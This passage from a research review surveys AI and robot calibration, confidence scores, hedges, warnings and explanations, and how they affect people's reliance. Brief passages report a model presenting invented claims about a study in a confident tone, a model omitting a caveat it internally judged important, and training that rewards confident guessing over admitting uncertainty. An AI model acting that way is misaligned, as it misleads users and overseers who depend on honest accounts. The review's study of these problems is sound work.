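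ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from 2025 and 2026 the same 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence score with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, words from books and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. ECE ranged from 0.067 for a version of GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had an ECE of 0.053.

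Larger models tended to be better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Calibration also depends heavily on the task. On *MSQA* (2026), a test of knowledge about different cultures, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis, then had it try.

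| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | Claude Fable 5 | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Financial documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

(The figures for financial documents come from the easier version of the test, in which the models had only the documents they needed.)

GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 of its answers, so its scores would hardly have helped a user decide which ones to check. Claude Fable 5's scores were more informative. Its answers were right 95% of the time when it stated 90% confidence or more, and 65% of the time when it stated 80% to 89%. But the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so these figures probably overstate the models' overconfidence.

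On the conjectures, the model's estimates were badly calibrated but had some resolution. They implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved 9. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. Its AUROC was 0.71, the same as that of the perfectly calibrated advisor in the example above. A mathematician could use its scores to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

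The study had only nine successes, too few to measure resolution precisely. The model also chose the problems itself, keeping only those it gave at least a 50% chance of success. This tends to select problems whose difficulty it has underestimated, so its estimates might be less inflated for an ordinary list of problems.

A system can also show doubt by declining to answer, and models differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that out of 100 questions it got about 22 wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its published rates imply about 59 right answers and only about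 5 wrong ones.

Someone who can easily check an answer might prefer Fable 5.1, which gets more right. Someone who can't check would face a wrong answer about one time in four with Fable 5.1, and about one time in 14 with Gemini 4 Carbon. A net score can hide this tradeoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, though their net scores were nearly the same.

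### Why training can reward confident guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident mistakes to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text by training on a collection of it. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

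A model could avoid these mistakes by declining to answer, but the second stage, when developers refine the model and judge it by its test scores, often discourages this. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

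Human judgement can have the same effect. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. *Position* (2026) cites more recent research in which reinforcement learning also worsened calibration.

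Kalai and colleagues propose that tests tell the model how sure it should be before answering. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose 1 point on average by answering, and one that is 95% likely to be right would gain half a point. (The paid participants in the film experiments faced the same rule with a target of 50%.)

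Developers can also train a model's stated confidence directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes training that penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome, as the Brier score does. For a model that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% brings an average penalty of 0.24 and stating 90% brings 0.33. The penalty is lowest when stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Training therefore need not produce overconfidence, though a model trained this way on one kind of question may still be badly calibrated on another.

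### Why a robot may not detect its own failure

A robot can turn on a warning light only if something in it registers a fault. A stalled wheel or a low battery is easy to measure, but an out-of-date map is much harder to detect. Suppose builders closed off an exit last week, but a guide robot's sensors still match the walls around it to its old map almost perfectly. Its software will calculate with high confidence that it is in the right place on the right route, and the robot will lead people to the closed exit. The software calculates that confidence from the same sensors and map that led to the mistake.

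The Royal Majesty's alarm did not sound for a similar reason, because both positions it compared had come to depend on the same data. To catch such failures, a system needs independent information, such as readings from a different kind of sensor or a limit on how long a route should take.

A system will still miss some of its own failures. Suppose a robot fails on 10 trips out of 100 and turns on a warning light for 8 of those failures, with no false alarms. It will fail on 2 of the 92 trips without a warning. When the light stays off, the risk of failure is about 2% instead of 10%, but people who take this as proof that nothing is wrong have no protection on those two trips.

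This makes it hard for a robot to follow the 2016 staged-fire paper's recommendation and show clearly when it is malfunctioning. The hidden researcher who steered the robot in that experiment knew when it was making a mistake, but an autonomous robot would have to detect its own mistakes.

Designers can do more about limits they know in advance. A Tesla with a suitable map, for example, could have blocked automatic steering on roads that its manual ruled out, without needing to detect a failure. A known limit also allows an earlier handover. A car that warns its driver a minute before a difficult junction leaves much more time to take over than one that hands over control in the middle of it.

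### Signals that mislead

A warning can be true and still serve the maker more than the user. Villavicencio and colleagues note that all the major chatbot platforms warn users that the system can make mistakes. A company can point to this warning after a serious error, even though the same warning appeared beside every correct answer. Newcomers can learn from it that the system is fallible, and a later section covers whether general warnings change what people do. But the warning doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong, however often it is repeated.

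Too much doubt can also be dishonest. If the advisor in the example attached "50%" to all 100 answers, its maker would avoid blame for its mistakes. But a person who is right 70% of the time would ignore it and get 70 answers right, instead of the 82 they would get with honest scores.

A system's confident tone can contradict the doubt it expresses elsewhere. Sánchez reports that Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, presented accurate tables of results together with three invented claims about the study's design. The tone gave no sign of which parts were invented, and Sánchez found out only by checking the documents. One case can't show how often this happens, but a general notice that the model can make mistakes would not have helped to locate the invented claims.

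Leaving out a doubt can have the same effect. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model seemed to represent a caveat as important but left it out of the reply. These came mostly from conversations that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common the problem is. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of how Anthropic assesses an earlier model, defines honesty to include not creating false impressions through framing. By that standard, a fluent, unqualified answer with a disclaimer in small print below it is not fully honest, even if the disclaimer is true.

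On the Royal Majesty's bridge, the small GPS screen similarly contradicted the map on the console. Evacuation robots may be especially prone to this contradiction, because the beacon lights and forceful gestures that Wagner recommends for getting people to leave a building look just as convincing when the robot is lost. A robot that can't confirm its route could switch off the beacon and lower its arms, instead of adding a spoken warning while it keeps pointing.

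## Do confidence scores and hedges improve reliance?

A confidence score or a hedge gives people a reason to hesitate, which may change how often they follow a system, how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and how good their final decisions are. How often they follow the system can change without the other two changing, for example if a hedge makes people reject right and wrong answers alike.

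### Pilots with an icing aid

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder's experiment mentioned earlier, tested aids for handling icing, which can make an aircraft stall. In the study, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had an aid that described the icing, and nine had one that told them what to do. Accurate information helped, but pilots who got inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, especially if the aid gave commands.

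McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a confidence display would help pilots using an aid that detected icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time, according to slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association.

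Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. This suggests that they relied on both the display and the aircraft's behaviour, which gave them separate evidence about whether the aid was right.

A display may not need to be on all the time. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada propose detecting badly calibrated trust from people's behaviour and showing a cue only when their trust seems to need correcting. In a related experiment by the same researchers, people who got any kind of cue had better-calibrated trust than people who got none, according to NDIA. A cue prompts people to reconsider, but doesn't necessarily tell them how likely the system is to fail.

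None of the guide-robot experiments described earlier included a confidence display, so it is unclear whether people in a smoky corridor would notice one.

### Useful scores with no gain in accuracy

People can respond sensibly to confidence scores without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people online to judge whether each of 40 people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight details, such as age and occupation, gave their own answer, and could then switch to the AI's answer. Half the participants also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

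Participants without scores switched to the AI's answer about equally often, whatever its confidence. Those with scores switched more often overall, mainly because they followed the AI more when its confidence was above 80%. Below 60%, they seemed to follow it slightly less than people without scores did. The pattern was the same when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer. So people with scores relied more on the answers most likely to be right, but their final accuracy did not clearly improve.

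Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of its confidence. Participants who went by the score alone therefore couldn't improve their accuracy by overriding the AI, even when its confidence was low, as in the earlier example where overriding reduced the number of right answers from 78 to 74. When its confidence was high, they had little to gain from following it more, because they rarely disagreed with it.

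The experiment had only 36 people who saw scores and 36 who didn't, so it could have missed a small improvement. Bansal and colleagues found that displaying an AI's confidence improved people's performance at two other tasks, answering questions and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament that paired 23 experienced players with 16 AI systems. The questions were chosen so that people and AI would tend to struggle with different ones, which gave people a better chance to contribute. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

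The teams of people and AI systems did better than either alone. But when people and AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was close to useless for deciding who was right. On one periodic table question, one system gave the wrong element with 93% confidence and the other gave the right one with 87%. Every team saw the confidence scores, so the tournament can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

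Confidence scores can have resolution across all of a system's answers but none among the answers the user disagrees with, which is where the user needs it. Suppose an AI gives 80 easy answers with 95% confidence and 20 hard ones with 60% confidence. The hard answers are wrong more often, so the scores help predict which answers are wrong. But if the user already agrees with all the easy answers, they can disagree only with hard ones, which all have the same score.

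The teams made better use of the systems' track records. In another part of the game, the AI systems could answer on their own, and a team could mute one it distrusted. A system's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams.

### Hedges in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, and small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it.

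| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Someone who is "not 100% sure" could still be 95% sure, yet hardly anyone relied on the answer given with that phrase. The word "maybe" probably contributed, since reliance was 8% or lower for every listed phrase that included it. A hedge like this works almost like an instruction to ignore the answer, so it is a poor way to express mild doubt.

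Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges improve people's decisions. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could look things up, and most also saw answers from a made-up AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", while others saw an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but".

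First-person hedges made people less confident in the AI's answers and less likely to agree with them, and more of their own final answers were right. A further analysis suggested that their accuracy improved because they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that could be due to chance. This doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better, because the difference between the two kinds of hedge could also be due to chance.

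The gain in accuracy is surprising because Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges probably helped because the AI was no better than a coin toss, and almost any other source was more accurate. Suppose a hedge makes someone look up the answer instead of following the AI, and they are then right 65% of the time. The hedge raises their chance of being right by 15 percentage points if the AI is right 50% of the time, but lowers it by 25 points if the AI is right 90% of the time.

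In its design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, Microsoft cites this experiment and suggests using first-person hedges to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with actual users.

Hedges can be informative if they match the model's own confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities inside three language models with people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right. The 301 participants saw only the question and the model's written explanation. If a model assigns 46% to an answer and a reader thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right, the explanation has not conveyed the model's uncertainty. They call the overall mismatch between the two kinds of confidence the *calibration gap*. The *discrimination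 gap* is the difference in how well each kind separates right answers from wrong ones.

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then had the models write explanations with three levels of doubt and three lengths. Both gaps narrowed when the level of doubt matched the model's internal confidence.

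These results concern people's beliefs about a system, which people don't always act on. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models' confidence was much lower overall than it would be on an ordinary set of questions.

### Hedges on the right answers and the wrong ones

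*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, a newer experiment, separates the effect of hedging from the effect of hedging the right things. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which pieces to place but can't see what it does. The AI's usual message was only that it had placed the piece. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves, only 36.4% of which were right, and asked whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction.

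The next table shows how often people accepted right and wrong moves. The last column, calculated from those rates, is the share of all moves where people accepted a right one or declined a wrong one.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Added description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
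| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

People given only the usual message could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A plain description of the piece helped a good deal, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew the answers, put them on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. With those hedges, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

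No real system can place hedges this way, because that would require knowing which moves were wrong. When the researchers used the AI's own uncertainty to place the hedges instead, people perceived the AI as equally unsure but made no better decisions than with the description alone. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% error rate across all moves. People accepted correct moves 49% of the time when they were hedged, while people who saw the same moves without a hedge accepted them 87% of the time.

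Since most moves were wrong, someone who rejected every move would have made a good decision 64% of the time. Badly placed hedges would harm decisions more with a better AI. If 90% of moves were right and people responded the same way, those who saw only descriptions would make good decisions 75% of the time, compared with 59% for those who also saw the AI's own hedges.

The AI's uncertainty failed partly because it didn't reflect a common cause of mistakes, similar-looking pieces. In separate tests, three models, including GPT-5.5, correctly reported more uncertainty when instructions were vague. But adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% while barely changing the reported uncertainty. The models often settled on a single look-alike instead of spreading their confidence over several pieces. A guide robot with an outdated map can likewise make more mistakes without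 reporting more uncertainty.

People in this experiment only said what they would do and never saw the consequences. In a live game, a request for clarification might have exposed some mistakes. The models seldom generated such requests, doing so after 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions when they received the puzzle as images.

### Marking the whole answer, its steps or its words

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer might help people decide what to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions, using a set-up modelled on Kim and colleagues' study. The AI again answered half of the questions correctly. A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

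| | No marking | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answers that were right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, but the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so their accuracy did not improve. Scores for the whole answer or for each step didn't clearly change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own final answers.

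The scored steps had the clearest effect on checking. People who saw them clicked a link in 32% of cases and searched the web in 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram of scored steps as a substitute for outside checks. That would be worrying, because the same model produced both the diagram and the answer.

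Most of the drop in web searches among people with scored steps was on right answers, which didn't need checking, so the drop is less worrying than the overall figures suggest. These people searched for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, which means they searched on wrong answers about as often as people without marking did overall. However, they clicked on fewer links even when the answer was wrong, and their final accuracy was no better.

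The experiment is a poor test of what good markings could do. The researchers deliberately left the uncertainty estimates uncorrected, as a real product might, and such estimates are often too confident. They also balanced the questions for correctness and amount of uncertainty, so the markings may have done little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each kind of marking had its own design and its own way of estimating uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only reason the groups differed.

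Checking answers also has limits. One participant reported carefully verifying answers online and being very confident in the results, but was right only half the time.

### Can people correct for biased scores?

If a system's confidence scores are too high but still separate right answers from wrong ones, a user could learn to discount them. Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants saw an AI's answer about which colour of moving dots was most common, along with its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could base their judgement only on the score. After every round, they found out whether their judgement was correct.

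The AI was right half the time in every version, but its confidence scores differed. In the unbiased version, the best rule was to believe it whenever its confidence was above 50%. The threshold was 75% in the overconfident version and 25% in the underconfident one. In the reversed version, low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
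|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for confidence scores that were too high or too low, and ended up doing about as well as people with unbiased scores. With the overconfident AI, they believed 62% of its wrong answers at first, but by the end they believed only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for, and 44% of participants who saw them were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions.

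Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If the AI states a confidence of *c*, the person believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its score. After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to how far the person's belief was from the outcome. With the overconfident AI, average *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and average *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. On those averages, a person who saw a stated 60% would at first believe the AI had about a 70% chance of being right, but by the end only about 32%. A person has to make *w* negative to cope with reversed scores. The people who failed to learn ended with *w* close to zero, so they ignored the scores.

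The experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal participant could have been correct 97% of the time, far more often than the puzzle-playing AI's scores would allow. Participants also got immediate feedback, whereas chatbot users may seldom get any. And learning to interpret scores doesn't make the scores themselves any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

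### When a signal helps

A signal can improve a decision only if it identifies cases where the user has a better option than following the system. In the income task, the scores separated more reliable answers from less reliable ones, but participants had no better judgement of their own to use instead. In the puzzle, people could ask a question or undo the move, but the AI's own hedges didn't indicate when to do so. Hedges helped there only when the researchers placed them on wrong moves.

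The hedges on medical answers raised accuracy even though they were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, but only with an AI that was wrong half the time. The maker of such an unreliable system could get much the same benefit by telling people to look everything up. Random hedges are therefore a poor model for a system that is usually right.

Calibration matters most to people who take a confidence score at face value. Someone who asks a chatbot a single medical question has no chance to learn that the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. A user who gets regular feedback can learn to adjust for this, so for them resolution, or how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, matters more.

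There is less evidence about timing, because none of these experiments compared the same signal given early and late. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots saw the aid's confidence change while they could still reverse their actions. If a guide robot signals low confidence only when it reaches a blocked exit, the people following it may have no time to try another door.

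## Do warnings, apologies, explanations and forced reflection reduce overreliance?

Confidence scores and hedges help little if a system's stated confidence is no lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Other measures rely on people to spot the wrong answers themselves. Designers can warn people that the system makes mistakes, show them its reasoning, or make them think before they see its advice. They can also have a robot apologise after a mistake, but this is meant to win back trust. If people reject more wrong advice after one of these measures, they may have become better at telling it from right advice, or they may only have become more doubtful of all advice. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking whether people still accept right advice.

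### Warnings about mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings on an invented medical task. Participants looked at tissue samples of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a disease. The correct answer depended only on which colour was more common. For the first 60 samples, participants also saw an AI's recommendation, which was wrong on the 10 samples with one particular 60:40 mix of colours. They then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

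In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. One group in the third experiment read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the mix that the AI got wrong.

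| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

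The warnings had a modest effect in the first two experiments, where what people had read accounted for about 4% of the variation between participants. In the first experiment, only the "20% wrong" group made clearly fewer errors than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the phase with the AI. Vicente and Matute recommend highlighting a system's error rate, but the evidence for this wording is weak because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not clearly differ. In the third experiment, the warning made no clear difference while people had the AI. About a third of their answers on these samples were wrong, compared with 4% for people working alone.

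The evidence that warnings limit the spread of bias is also mixed. In the second experiment, warned people made about half as many of the AI's mistakes as unwarned people after it was removed. In the third, only unwarned people still made clearly more errors than people who had never had the AI, but the warned group did not do clearly better than the unwarned group. In the first two experiments, warnings had no clear effect on how people classified evenly mixed samples, where they could only guess and might repeat the AI's bias.

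The students in the first experiment did about equally well on samples where the AI was right, whatever they had read, so the warning seems to have made them more selective, not just more doubtful. But they could see which colour was more common, so they could easily tell good advice from bad.

Warnings seem to work less well when the answer is harder to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment that tested three measures, including a permanent disclaimer, on 400 people who answered law school admission questions and estimated quantities from images. All three measures reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

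A warning can also reduce people's trust in a good system. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with a warning about bias.

### Apologies and promises

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tried to restore people's trust in a robot that had taken them on a detour through a simulated office. In the emergency that followed, 71% of people followed a robot that had guided them well and 24% followed one that had not. The researchers added a short message in a speech bubble above the robot. As soon as they reached the meeting room, some participants saw an apology for the delay or a promise to do better. Others saw one of these messages only when the emergency began and they had to choose an exit. Another group saw "This exit is closer" at that point.

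The messages shown on arrival had no clear effect. All three messages shown during the emergency made people more likely to follow the robot, at about the same rate as they followed a robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble did not clearly raise the rate, so the messages probably did more than draw attention to the robot. The researchers suggest that a promise about "next time" has little effect because there may be no next time, whereas a promise about "this time" applies to the choice people are about to make.

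The late promise worked clearly better than the early one, but the difference between the early and late apologies could be due to chance. The groups were also small. After the researchers excluded people who could not later identify the robot's message, 319 participants remained, including 25 in the early-promise group and 33 in the late-promise group. The two main comparison groups received no message, so they were not screened this way and may have included more inattentive people.

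None of the messages made the robot better at finding exits. "This exit is closer" wasn't accurate, since the exit was about as far away as the marked one. An apology makes overtrust worse if it restores trust in a robot that is still faulty. Suppose a robot that has got lost once has a 40% chance of leading people to a blocked exit. If 24 out of 100 people follow it, about 10 end up there. If a well-timed apology raises the number of followers to 71, about 28 do.

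People in the simulation also lost little by not following the robot. Of the 149 who did not follow it, 126 went to the nearby marked exit, and only 5 failed to get out in time. Restoring trust is more useful if the robot is the best guide available and someone has fixed the fault. In the physical staged fire, people followed the robot even though it had got lost and had not apologized, so a designer would have had no reason to restore their trust.

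### Explanations that persuade

An explanation could help people reject wrong advice by letting them see where the reasoning fails, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined these effects in three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering law school admission questions. Each version of each task had about 100 participants, and the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw highlighted phrases that supported the answer or, for the law school questions, a short written argument.

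Explanations did not clearly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time with the AI's explanations and 89% with confidence scores alone. Explanations tended to help people when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law school questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On those two tasks, explanations made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. People found most of the AI's mistakes there easy to spot, and this may have made them suspicious.

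The researchers also tried showing people the argument for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Those who doubted the AI still had to work out the right answer themselves.

More recently, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points because people followed the AI more often and most of its advice was right, not because they caught more of its mistakes.

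The researchers also showed some people two extra verdicts from the AI, one based only on the car's photographs and one based only on its specifications. This raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but people overrode wrong advice less often, 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 55% of the time, the extra verdicts would make their decisions worse overall.

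People treated agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the AI was right, but disagreement did not change their decisions. The researchers had chosen cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was not evidence of accuracy in this experiment. Outside the experiment it may well be, so it is understandable that agreement reassured people. It is harder to explain why disagreement did not make them more cautious.

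### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who said which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

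The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones it made people more selective, reducing overreliance and raising accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" reduced overreliance less than the highlighted path, and no more than showing the AI's answer alone. They contained the same information, but people had to trace the route themselves.

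The earlier rule for when a check is worth making explains this pattern. Suppose the AI is wrong on one maze in five and a mistake is as bad as losing five minutes. A check is then worth at most one minute. If a large maze takes three minutes to solve but a highlighted path takes 30 seconds to follow, checking is worthwhile only if the path is highlighted. A small maze that takes 15 seconds to solve is worth checking with or without the highlighted path. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people overrelied less when they were paid more for right answers, as the rule predicts.

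In the clearest version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect a path going through a wall could withhold the answer. Every wrong explanation in the mazes also had to contain a visible mistake. A chatbot can give a wrong answer with a fluent explanation that has no obvious flaw, and checking it may require another source.

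Some of language models' explanations contain visible flaws. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers suggest using software to find and highlight such contradictions. This would help people spot some wrong answers, but not those with a consistent explanation.

### When there is no time to explain

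People leaving a burning building don't have time to study a robot's reasoning. Penn State's project *CAREER: No Time to Explain*, which runs from June 2021 to May 2027 with $500,000 from the US National Science Foundation, aims to develop robots that prevent overtrust during an evacuation. The researchers want to learn which situations and experiences lead people to trust a robot too much, enable robots to detect overtrust from people's behavior, and find commands and explanations that correct it.

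The second goal is especially difficult. A person who follows a robot and never looks at the exit signs trusts it a great deal, but whether that is too much depends on how likely the robot is to be wrong. A robot that can't identify its own mistakes could detect complete trust and still have no basis for discouraging it.

The third goal includes ways for a robot to assert authority and explain itself. Both may persuade people to follow the robot whether or not it is right. To prevent overtrust, the robot would also need to discourage people from following it when it detected evidence that its route might be wrong, for example by telling them to follow the exit signs.

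### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick decision and push people to think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and asking a doctor to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The three measures did not clearly differ from each other, so the table combines them.

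| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

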